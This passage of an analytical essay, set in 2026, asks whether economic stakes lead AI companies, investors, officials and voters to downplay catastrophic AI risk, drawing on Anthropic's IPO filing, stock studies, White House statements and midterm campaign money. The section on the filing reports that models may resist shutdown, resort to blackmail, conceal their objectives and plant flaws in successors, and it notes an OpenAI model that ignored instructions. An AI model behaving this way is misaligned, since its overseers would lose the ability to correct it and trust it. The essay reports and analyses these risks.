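Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September, warning that the leading AI companies were "gambling with our lives" (Semafor, *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). One of his colleagues then publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. An Anthropic employee could say this publicly, whereas tobacco scientists who thought their product was deadly mostly told their managers, and the public learned of it only later, from the archives.

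Coxon left before he fully owned his shares, NDTV reported. Anthropic went public ten weeks later at a price that would have made many employees rich. Because his warning cost him something, it is better evidence of a sincere belief than a similar warning from someone whose salary continues, though not better evidence that the belief is true.

Employees of AI companies also backed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: letting outside evaluators work inside the companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, posted "Dario is right", the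 news agency ANI reported. President Trump rejected any slowdown.

Amodei also warned that month that within six to twelve months AI might be able to lead a swarm of agents that takes over the whole internet, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The forecast is specific enough that people will be able to judge by September 2027 whether he exaggerated.

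Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave his general estimate of the danger on The Logan Bartlett Show, a podcast, in October 2023. He put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation at 10–25%. Anthropic was then worth a few billion dollars, and it is now worth several hundred times as much. If his growing stake had pushed his public estimate down, the effect should have shown by now, but press profiles in October 2026 still gave 10–25%. However, the evidence about the danger also changed over that time, and without the stake he might have raised his estimate to, say, 40%.

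### Those who call the fears excessive

Jensen Huang, who led the chip designer Nvidia until late 2026, told reporters in Paris in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. He accused Amodei of thinking the technology so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Few companies would lose more from a slowdown than Nvidia, which, according to Fortune, took in $96.2 billion in the three months to July 2026, $89 billion of it from data centres.

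Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied in September that the industry didn't need to slow down, although he mentioned that Meta had delayed a model over safety concerns. Meta makes its money from advertising and gives some of its models away. Akshay Krishnaswamy is the chief architect of Palantir, which sells software built on other companies' models. He told Mills that people could use "human willpower" to work out how to develop AI safely, partly through open models. Yann LeCun, who puts the chance of extinction below 0.01%, has a start-up developing a different kind of AI from the one Anthropic and OpenAI sell.

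Each of these opinions suits the speaker's business. So does Amodei's, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer. Since everyone involved has a motive, motives can't show who is right, but an opinion that goes against the speaker's interest carries some extra weight. Coxon's is the clearest example among those who are worried. The equivalent among sceptics would be someone who had given up a fortune to say that AI was safe, but it is hard to imagine how anyone would come to do that. Huang's departure from Nvidia won't clearly show whether his opinion depends on his financial interest, since he presumably still owns a large block of its shares.

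### Four explanations for the warnings

The simplest explanation is that the executives believe their own warnings. Other explanations are that the warnings advertise a powerful product, that they help bring in rules that burden rivals, and that they protect the company in court.

Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies' warnings serve as advertising and diversion. He points out that Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them stopped developing them. He compares this to the Hyperloop, a high-speed transport scheme that he thinks Musk promoted in 2013 to undermine a planned Californian railway. He adds that technology companies still use the tobacco industry's method of disputing the evidence when it comes to present harms. When Meta and YouTube were accused in early 2026 of designing addictive products, their experts argued that the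 evidence was too weak to blame them. If he is right, companies play down the dangers they can be sued for now and talk up future ones.

The view that AI companies' warnings are advertising fits some warnings better than others. A company that calls its model a superb hacker is also praising it, and a customer who wants software written may be impressed. But no customer wants an agent that ignores its instructions or hides what it is doing. When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it said the model ignored its instructions, and Anthropic has told investors that its models are getting better at hiding their actions. A sceptic can reply that admitting to these problems makes a company look honest, but by that reasoning almost any statement would count as advertising.

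Rules can also favour big companies. If following a new law costs $50 million a year, that is about 0.14% of Anthropic's revenue of $35 billion over the last twelve months, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $100 million. This gives Anthropic a reason to lobby for expensive rules, but its record is mixed. It supported SB 53, a Californian law that requires large developers to be open about safety. But *What could be more topical on the EAF*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarises the case of a critic who accuses Anthropic of opposing independent agencies, mandatory safety plans and enforcement before any harm has occurred. Anthropic also shared a draft bill with Congress that would have replaced much state law with federal rules. According to the advocate Nathan Calvin, those rules would also have made it very hard for the government to block an AI system. Anthropic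 therefore seems more likely to want light rules for itself than to be using heavy ones to hurt its rivals.

| Explanation | What would support it | What happened by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere warning | Private fear at least as great as public fear, and costly action | Coxon described private fear. Both companies paused some work, but neither stopped building better models |
| Advertisement | Warnings that stress power and leave out disobedience | Companies stressed both |
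| Rules that burden rivals | Lobbying for strict rules that small companies can't afford | Support for some rules and opposition to strict ones |
| Legal protection | Warnings mainly in documents that courts read, in similar words at every company | Warnings began years before any filing, and lengths differ widely |

Internal messages would distinguish these explanations much better than public conduct does. Useful evidence would be an email in which an executive who warns of extinction calls the idea useful nonsense, or one in which he asks colleagues to tone down a sincere warning. The explanations can also all be true of the same company, since its founder may be frightened, its lawyers careful, and its sales staff aware of a sales opportunity.

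### Anthropic's prospectus

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement, or S-1, the document a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Three days later it published *When AI Builds Itself*, which argued for having the option to slow AI development. itbb's *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* remarked on the timing and suggested that the S-1 would show how seriously to take the argument.

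Anthropic's S-1 became public on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 are about risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Most of the risks are ordinary, such as competition, regulation, and the loss of important staff or customers, but some are unusual for a company filing. According to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Its AI Could Blackmail Humans*, Anthropic wrote that its models might "resist shutdown" or resort to blackmail, and that it could face accusations of "digital slavery" if people came to regard them as sentient.

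Anthropic wrote that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused or weaponised it or let it act with a high degree of autonomy. It presented this as a concern raised by people "within our organization" and by outside researchers, regulators and others in the industry, without committing itself to a view of how large the danger is. It gave no numerical estimate in that sentence, although its chief executive has been giving one for three years.

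Anthropic wrote that its models do a growing share of its research, "including our safety research" (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It said that misaligned models could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in their successors, and that flaws passed from one generation of models to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate". It added that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". It also said that development could move too fast for the company to evaluate and safeguard new models.

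Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, read the S-1 closely and concluded that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot". His main complaints were that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company treats keeping models under control as ordinary engineering. He also objected that the business centers on a plan to "close the loop", which means having AI do the work of building better AI, because Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. The risk pages describe this same process as something the company could become unable to check.

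The opposing view is that American securities law forced Anthropic to be frank. Brian Mulberry of Zacks Investment Management told Boston 25 News that companies listing in the United States must set out their risks very clearly. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk but hardly for including an extra one, so its lawyers have good reason to list everything.

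The law explains why Anthropic included pages on risk, but not their content. Under the same law, SpaceX, which also develops AI, devoted 38 of the more than 250 pages in its June listing document to risks. The comparison is rough because much of SpaceX's business is rockets, but Anthropic plainly chose to include more than it had to.

The law does affect the form of the warnings. Its purpose is to protect investors' money, so a danger belongs in the S-1 only to the extent that it threatens the company's results. Before the filing, the website The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would present the risk of extinction as regulatory exposure, damage to its reputation and legal liability, and it mostly did. Anthropic warned, for example, that developing models faster than it could make them safe might lead to incidents and regulation that "could adversely affect our business". That phrase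 leaves out the harm to everyone else. Mowshowitz is right that the S-1 understates what Amodei says elsewhere, but the kind of document it is probably accounts for much of the difference.

Of the four kinds of conduct, concealment is a poor description of the S-1, because Anthropic named the worst outcome and explained how its own plans could contribute to it. An open trade-off isn't quite right either, because the filing's 93 pages about risk don't show whether the company thinks the chance of catastrophe is 0.1% or 25%.

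### The listing

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The company and its existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising $81.3 billion, the most ever in an IPO, according to The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026). Investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were available. The price opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, which valued the company at about $1.75 trillion, counting all promised shares. The shares rose on a day when the main American share indexes fell to their lowest in seven months, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

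The warnings didn't put buyers off. Buyers may not have read them, or may have taken them as boilerplate. They may also have believed the warnings and bought anyway, which can be rational for reasons unrelated to safety.

According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Amodei promised that day that Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they were safe and would stay under human control. He also promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". He argued that its stronger finances made these promises easier to keep.

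Anthropic's founders together hold a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, so the new shareholders can't outvote them. A year's pause would be very expensive but wouldn't bankrupt the company. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion of commitments to buy computing power. Spread evenly over seven to ten years, the period The Wall Street Journal gives for Anthropic's main cloud contracts, these would come to $80–114 billion a year. The company had nearly $132 billion at the end of June and raised about $105 billion more in November, including a private sale of shares. That would cover roughly two to three years of those bills even if it had no customers.

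The founders can still come under pressure in other ways. Many employees' wealth now depends on the share price, and the research firm PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as shareholders who had to wait become free to sell. Anthropic must also pay for much of its computing power whether or not it uses it. This makes an idle data centre look wasteful, and training another model is the cheapest way to use computing power that is already paid for.

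### Whether share prices reflect the danger

If share prices reflected AI's dangers, they might provide an estimate of them from people with money at stake. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, looked for such an estimate. She started with 387,051 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 and kept the 7,787 that contained both a word for AI and a word for risk. Software sorted these articles into 18 topics. She dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk and matched the other 14 to the seven categories in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of more than 1,700 risks.

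For each category she measured how far each day's coverage exceeded what earlier days would have predicted, then estimated how strongly each company's shares responded to this unexpected coverage. Investors usually demand a higher return for holding shares that do badly in bad times, so if a kind of AI risk worries them, the shares most sensitive to news about it should earn noticeably different returns from the least sensitive ones.

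That happened in only one category, misinformation. The fifth of shares most sensitive to news about it earned 0.49–0.57% a month more (about 6–7% a year) than the least sensitive fifth, after allowing for the usual influences on returns. The effect held in all 30 versions of her main regression. It was less consistent when she compared portfolios of shares directly, with only 24 of 75 versions statistically significant, even by a loose standard. News about privacy and security, about malicious use, and about jobs and the environment had no reliable effect.

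The category's name is misleading, because its score came entirely from one topic, which was mostly about elections, government policy and the regulation of AI. The score peaked when the EU passed its AI Act, when the White House issued an executive order, and when technology companies made voluntary safety commitments. Shen concludes that investors were responding to how clear the rules on AI were. Investors seem to care about what governments will do, which fits the fall in share prices after the November votes on data centres.

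Her study can't show whether investors worry about a catastrophe. The category for AI safety and system failures received no weight because the software matched none of the 14 topics to it. The sample included articles on the subject, one of them about an AI pioneer who feared human extinction, but too few to form their own topic. Shen had expected this category to have little effect, because most technical failures so far have hurt particular firms and users.

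Even a perfect version of the study would have trouble measuring how likely investors think extinction is. Suppose an investor expects $100 to become $110 in AI shares or $104 in a savings account if everyone survives, but believes there is a 10% chance that everyone dies first. Both investments would be worthless in that case, so their expected values fall to $99 and $93.60, and the shares are still the better choice by the same proportion. Mowshowitz makes the same point about Anthropic's shares and its bonds, which would perform identically if the company killed everyone. A high price for Anthropic's shares is therefore compatible with any belief about extinction. Prices could be more informative about smaller disasters, since a serious accident that led governments to shut down training would hurt AI companies far more than other companies.

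### Promises and conduct

In an earlier safety policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped the pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that under the new version the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. The company argues that if a careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will carry on and set the pace. Calvin quotes a later comment from Anthropic that "you can't do safety from second place".

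This fits the pattern expected of an open trade-off. But a financial stake can also influence a company without lowering its estimate of the danger, by leading it to believe that its own pause would make little difference. Nobody can check that belief. Suppose the overall chance of catastrophe is 20%, and that if one company stopped, the others would still bring it to 19%. Stopping then lowers the risk by one percentage point, not twenty, which may not be worth the loss of a trillion-dollar business. If the others would only bring it to 15%, stopping lowers the risk by five points.

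The argument isn't obviously false, since rivals exist and some are in countries that wouldn't follow. But it is least convincing when the company making it is ahead, and in October Mowshowitz thought Anthropic clearly had the best model available. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

In the autumn Calvin and Amodei argued in public about whether Anthropic lives up to its words. Calvin listed some $500 billion of computing deals, an in-house chip design team, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Anthropic's own figure that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI development work. He also listed the dropped pledge, the letter to Congress and the draft bill. Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money. It supported SB 53, blocked many legitimate biology questions to stop a few dangerous ones, and delayed its Mythos model. It doesn't sell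 to companies based in China, and it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, after which President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using them.

Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, but thinks that in several cases other considerations forced Anthropic to make them. Most of Amodei's examples concern who may use the models and for what, while most of Calvin's concern how fast Anthropic builds them. The main exception is the delay to Mythos, which held back a release but did not halt work on later models. Anthropic seems willing to lose sales for the sake of safety, but much less willing to slow development.

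OpenAI's record is almost the reverse of Anthropic's. It has generally said less about extinction, but in 2026 it gave up a finished flagship model and interrupted its own training more than once. It had also had a worse accident than Anthropic. By late October Mowshowitz was already expecting the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so giving up the model may delay OpenAI by only a few months.

### Evaluators inside the companies

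Embedded evaluators are the only part of Amodei's plan that the companies could start without agreeing on anything else. These outside experts would see systems before the public did, along with any misbehaviour that never left the developer's network.

Mills reports two doubts about the evaluations. Some evaluators have close ties to the industry, and they draw on a common pool of investors and funders. The work is also getting harder, because companies deploy thousands of agents at once and the newest models reveal less than earlier ones about how they reach their answers. Even an honest evaluator working inside a company could therefore miss something important.

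Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. He thinks nobody can currently scale up AI safely. If he is right, evaluators are documenting a mistake, and the companies should not use any of their computing power to improve models. He also told Mills that AI companies' staff still invite him to give talks, and that they keep asking themselves "Should we stop? Are we the good guys?" These questions suggest that they have not fully persuaded themselves there is no danger.

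An evaluator's independence depends on who can end its contract, who approves its report, and whether it can publish bad news that the company would prefer to keep back. General Motors, for example, acquired a veto over the Bureau of Mines' study of leaded gasoline. METR's account of the Hugging Face attack was detailed and embarrassing to OpenAI, which is encouraging, but Hugging Face had made the attack public six weeks earlier.

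## How governments and voters responded in 2026

Only governments can make every developer slow down at once, and in the autumn of 2026 the American government had to decide whether to try. On Saturday 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower development of the most capable models, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed. The government had known about the attack on Hugging Face since July, so the evidence of danger had changed little in the previous week. The main change was that a slowdown was now a serious proposal, in an economy that got roughly a third of its growth from building AI. The weeks that followed are therefore the best available test of how officials respond to a danger when taking it seriously becomes expensive.

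### AI shares on 14 September

On Monday 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei's essay, AI shares fell around the world. The table's closing figures come from La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/14/2026* (2026) and RTTNews' *U.S. Stocks Pare Early Losses But Still Close Mostly Lower* (2026), and its earlier figures come from ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026) and Reuters' *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers* (2026).

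| Shares | Change | What a slowdown would probably mean for them |
|---|---|---|
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% | A later payout |
| GE Vernova, which makes power equipment | −8% (morning) | Fewer data centres to supply |
| American chip makers | −5.9% | Fewer orders |
| Meta and Alphabet | About +2% (morning) | Lower spending |
| American software companies | +3.3% | Later competition from AI |
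| S&P 500 | −0.5% | A mixture of these |

The explanation in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here* (Roytburg, 2026) is that investors were starting to separate companies that need endless spending on AI from companies that could profit by cutting it. This fits the earlier estimate that a joint slowdown would hurt chip makers far more than firms that only use AI.

Other news also hurt shares that day. Oil neared $110 a barrel after an attack closed a Saudi pipeline, and traders thought an interest rate rise that week was almost certain. But higher oil prices don't explain why chip makers' shares fell while software companies' shares rose.

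The fall was also brief. One trader told Reuters it was probably "more of a hiccup". The Nasdaq closed at a record a week later, according to STL.News' *Stock Market Today* (2026). Even after a bad day on 28 September, the Nasdaq and the S&P 500 were both higher than two weeks before, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday 9/28/2026* (2026). Stephen Brown estimates that a 20% fall in share prices takes about a percentage point off growth, so a 0.5% fall would take off about 0.025 points. The warning itself cost the economy almost nothing, though officials could still fear what would happen if more people believed it.

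### "Don't kill the Golden Goose!"

President Trump had already answered Amodei on Sunday, before the American markets opened. ETV Bharat reports that he played down the need for his administration to check AI's development and worried that America would lose its lead over China. On Monday he went further, calling the idea of AI taking over the world and destroying humanity "a HOAX" in one of six social media posts. In another, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026).

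Trump also made an economic argument for AI. In posts quoted in Hindustan Times' *Will be bigger than internet*, he wrote that AI and data centres would be the "Greatest Economic Development Engine in History", bigger than oil, gold or the internet, and added, "Don't kill the Golden Goose!" He claimed that AI was valuable and that there was no danger, rather than that its value justified the danger, but AI's economic value is no evidence that it is safe.

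The same day, Trump called Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put him on speakerphone, and Trump assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*).

The Los Angeles Times reported, without naming a source, that Trump privately feared public alarm about AI would hurt the markets. If the report is accurate, it gives Trump a financial motive for denying the danger. It doesn't show that he was lying, since by this account he feared the public's reaction to AI and not AI itself. The newspaper also reported that he had seen polls showing wide opposition to data centres in both parties, so he had an election to worry about too.

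### The accord and the warning system

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took a different position from the president. In September he said that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies and argued that they had to take responsibility for what they built (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*).

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised internal controls and outside reviews, but the accord has no enforcement mechanism or penalties, according to ITHome's *美财长贝森特批评 Anthropic、OpenAI 等风险警告*. Trump rejected new federal rules. He told reporters that the industry should largely regulate itself, while the Justice Department and the FBI enforced existing law, El Balad reported.

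The outside reviewers resemble the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed. The accord leaves out his other two proposals, which were both about coordinating the pace of development and would have cost the economy far more. Like Akerlof and Dickens's foundry worker, the administration accepted a precaution against something its president called a hoax, provided the precaution was cheap.

In an interview that Axios published on 3 October, Bessent called the warnings of extinction overblown and unhelpful. He said that alarm without solutions was not leadership (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). That was unfair to Amodei, who had offered three solutions. *贝森特批评AI风险警告是危言耸听* (Sina Finance, 2026) reports that when Axios asked about executives who wanted regulation, Bessent replied that they should slow down, then. But a company that slows down alone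 loses customers, and Altman had asked for the government's help with international coordination.

In the same interview Bessent said that the United States would propose a system for the two countries, it and China, to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He told Axios that his talks with the Chinese had covered AI agents beyond anyone's control and the use of AI by terrorists and other groups for cyberattacks or biological threats. He also worried that Chinese models with 80% or 90% of the abilities of American ones could spread around the world without safeguards.

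At least part of the administration therefore took seriously a danger that the president denied. As at Exxon, the people who wrote the public statements were not the people who studied the problem. Bessent's position, that America should accelerate safely and prepare for all scenarios, comes close to openly acknowledging a trade-off. But he did not estimate how likely the worst scenario is, so it is hard to tell whether he was weighing the danger or dismissing it.

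### Other explanations for the denial

Trump made the economic argument himself, so dependence on AI is an obvious explanation for what he said. There are several others.

Competition with China was his first argument, and he made it before American shares fell. It is a good reason to refuse a slowdown if one believes that China would carry on, but it doesn't justify calling the danger a hoax, because a country racing to develop AI still needs to know whether the technology could cause a catastrophe. Chinese officials disagreed with one another too. On 14 September the foreign ministry criticised "fearmongering" over AI, according to Bloomberg's *Global markets fall sharply as AI slowdown worries hit chipmakers* (2026). The day before, the minister of state security had warned that AI endangered China's national security, Gulf News reported.

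Trump's dislike of regulation and his habit of denial are harder to dismiss as explanations. He revoked his predecessor's order on AI oversight soon after returning to office in 2025, and took more than sixteen months to issue a fuller one of his own. Basu lists other things he has called hoaxes, among them climate change, the Russia investigation, his impeachments and the cost of living. Some of these had little to do with the economy, but nearly all threatened Trump's own standing. He might therefore have said the same about AI even if it had been a minor industry.

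Donors were on both sides of the debate. Elon Musk gave $250 million to groups supporting Trump before the 2024 election and put more than $445 million into the 2026 elections, yet he had endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. Huang agreed with Trump that the alarm was excessive. If donors shaped Trump's position, the size of their donations was not the only factor.

The administration also distrusted Anthropic. The Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk, and the government had temporarily banned one of its models. Trump accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" and asked when the leaders of any industry had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. He found the warning suspicious because it went against Amodei's interest. His adviser David Sacks blamed the alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Suspicion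 of Anthropic's motives is reasonable, but it can't fully explain the administration's response, since Altman, whom Trump had met the previous week, said much the same as Amodei.

The economic stake probably strengthened Trump's existing position. His policy hardly changed in September, because he had opposed strict rules from the start. But his language changed. On Sunday he played down the need for checks, and on Monday he denied the danger outright. The markets had fallen in between, but there had also been another day of headlines about Amodei, and an election was seven weeks away.

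Comparing governments gives a little more support to the economic explanation. France sought a United Nations Security Council meeting on AI, and the UN's human rights chief warned of "unprecedented risks". Neither France nor the UN has a stake in the American build-out. But both tend to favour international rules whatever the subject, so their concern is only weak evidence that a financial stake affects how governments treat the risks.

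### What the capture study can and cannot show

The donor explanation is a version of regulatory capture. The economist George Stigler, who made the theory famous, wrote that regulation "is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit (quoted in *Law Proofing the Future*, 2026). In May 2026, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues) tried to map how this happens with AI.

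Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and drew up a list of 27 mechanisms in five groups. Some are familiar, such as lobbying, political donations and the "revolving door" between government and companies. Others are ways of shaping debate, such as funding research, playing down harms or complaining of unfair treatment. The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles, 25 from their own collection and 75 from Reuters' coverage of three periods between late 2023 and early 2025, when governments were negotiating the EU's AI Act or holding international summits on AI.

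Two researchers independently labelled the mechanisms in each article. Their labels matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44 and did not overlap for 35, and they discussed the differences until they agreed. They found 249 instances across 89 of the 100 articles. Companies disregarding existing law and companies misinterpreting it were among the most frequent mechanisms. The most common justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, in 16% of articles, and that it is red tape, in 15%.

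The figure of 89 in 100 comes from a selected set of news articles, so it doesn't measure how much of AI policy industry has captured. The researchers chose articles about AI regulation, and many of the words they used to filter headlines, such as "antitrust", "OpenAI" and "Musk", pick out stories of conflict between companies and governments. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from their own collection but only 3% of those from Reuters, so the result depends heavily on who picks the articles. News reports also cover only what journalists notice, so lobbyists who work quietly and succeed may not appear at all.

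The study also counts attempts, whether or not they succeed. A company that complains about a badly drafted rule gets a label even if the complaint is justified and the government leaves the rule unchanged. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure the extent of capture or its causes. In the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, one of the researchers says they cannot draw a causal link between capture and people's loss of influence.

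The justifications are more useful than the total for assessing the argument about dependence. People can complain that rules slow innovation, create red tape or hurt competitiveness without lowering their estimate of the danger. The laws at issue also mostly concerned privacy, copyright, competition and labour, where nobody expects mass deaths. The study is therefore better evidence that companies stress exit costs than that they play down catastrophic risks.

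The simplest idea of capture also fits the events of September badly. The researchers describe governments that repeat the industry's views and ignore others, but in September the heads of three leading developers asked for a slower pace and the government refused. The government might still have been captured by a different part of the industry, such as Nvidia or the investors who oppose regulation.

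### Europe's postponed rules

The European Union's AI Act sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, deciding who gets credit or running medical devices. Most of these requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July an amending law postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Commission argued that the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready, and that simpler rules would help European firms compete.

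The standards bodies had missed their deadlines, as the Commission said. Birhane and colleagues cite reports that the Commission had also uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the law before it had fully applied. Both accounts can be right, but if the standards were finished early and nobody proposed bringing the dates forward, that would count against the Commission's explanation.

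Dependence can't explain much of the delay. Europe builds few of the leading models and has had a much smaller build-out than the United States. Its leaders are more afraid of missing the boom than of losing one they already have. The delay is also weak evidence about attitudes to catastrophic risk, because the Act's duties for developers of the most capable general models had applied since August 2025, and the amending law did not postpone them. The Commission temporarily put the cost of the rules ahead of their benefits without claiming that high-risk uses were safe, which is closer to an open trade-off than anything Trump wrote.

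### Campaign money in the midterms

American voters gave Democrats control of Congress on 3 November, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). Two networks of super PACs, which may spend unlimited money on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, had fought over AI regulation.

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation that overrides state laws |
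| Main backers | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and other safety advocates | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, Greg Brockman of OpenAI |
| Spending | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |

The spending figures and results come from NDTV Profit, which reported them before two of Leading the Future's races were decided. According to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, a tracker that counts only House and Senate races puts spending by all AI super PACs at $79 million.

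Leading the Future put much of its money into safe seats, so comparing its 85% win rate with Public First's 59% means little. Its clearest defeat was in South Carolina, where it spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won, although the state is heavily Republican.

Public First lost the most expensive fight, a New York primary in June. It spent about $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who had helped write the state's AI law, while the industry-funded Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him. Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

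Bores's defeat also hurt those who had paid for it. OpenAI employees protested so strongly that Brockman, the company's president, dropped a planned second donation of $25 million. In Florida the network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship and backed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

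That may have been premature, because blocking a law takes far less support than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto whatever passes.

### Did voters want AI to be safer?

In an NBC exit poll quoted by NDTV Profit, two-thirds of voters said that AI would harm society more than help it. This seems to fit the scrutiny view, since the build-out had grown enormously, the public had grown more worried, and politicians had responded. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, told the same outlet that members of Congress would now be much more afraid of opposing voters than of the industry's money.

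Candidates' results are weak evidence of this because the country swung strongly against Trump's party. Inflation had risen to 3.7%, and 77% of Americans rated the economy only fair or poor in a Fox News poll cited by the Los Angeles Times. If voters had been choosing mainly on AI, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to a Fortune tally that Stan reports.

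The local votes on data centres are stronger evidence. Voters restricted them in 40 of 41 ballot measures by Stan's count, and in 43 cities by NDTV Profit's. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, cites a tracker that counted close to 40 successful proposals, mostly in Ohio and Illinois. A swing of a few points between the parties can't produce such uniform results on measures that carry no party label. But the votes took place only where opponents had organised well enough to get a measure onto the ballot, so they don't show what the whole country would have chosen.

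The reasons voters gave had little to do with catastrophe. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, told Mansoor that people were judging data centres by what it is like to live near one. They worried about energy bills, the environment, their health and the power of technology companies. The exit poll question is broad enough to cover lost jobs and scams as well as extinction.

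Some candidates did raise AI's catastrophic risks. Jon Ossoff, who easily won his Senate race in Georgia, used his victory speech to talk about technology bosses who build bunkers while warning that their own product might wipe out humanity. Public First also helped elect Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who had written two of the most far-reaching state AI laws.

Voters have a simple reason to concentrate on local harms. Suppose a town of 50,000 people blocks a data centre that would have raised its electricity bills and slightly increased the risk of a global catastrophe. The town keeps the whole saving on its bills but receives only about one part in 160,000 of the benefit from the lower global risk, which it shares with 8 billion people. Even residents who fear extinction would find the bills a better reason to campaign. And if the company builds the same data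 centre in another state, the town still avoids the higher bills, but the global risk does not fall.

Newly elected Democratic governors in Georgia, Ohio and Texas have promised to suspend new data centre construction, Mansoor reports. If enough large states did so, developers would have less computing power to train models, which would slow them down and could reduce catastrophic risks, though nobody had those in mind. But this would be a crude way to make AI safer, because it would restrict hospitals' computers as well as the training of dangerous systems, and would not require developers to test anything.

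The vote doesn't show whether people who depend on AI economically play down its dangers. A family in Ohio with a higher electricity bill and few shares had little to lose from a slowdown, so its opposition would be expected whether or not money biases judgment. Counties that already pay for their schools with taxes on data centres would be a better test, but none of the reports on the measures separates them from other places.

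Markets reacted more strongly to voters than to the executives' warnings. The S&P 500 lost 0.5% on the Monday after Amodei's essay and far more in November, though the vote was only one of several causes of the November fall. If investors expect elected officials to slow the build-out, those officials will face the economic cost of doing so as soon as they take office. A governor who drops a moratorium and says the state can't afford it is openly making a trade-off. If, without new evidence, the same governor starts to say that worries about AI were exaggerated, that would be a sign of motivated discounting.

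## Whether people who rely on a technology worry less about it

The Ohio family with few shares had little to lose from an AI slowdown, so its vote can't show whether dependence makes people calmer. To find out, researchers need to study people who earn their living from a technology that endangers others. Climate researchers have found such people in Norway's oil industry and American coal counties. Most of them had no part in the oil companies' campaigns, though many will have heard the campaigns' claims.

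### Norwegian oil workers

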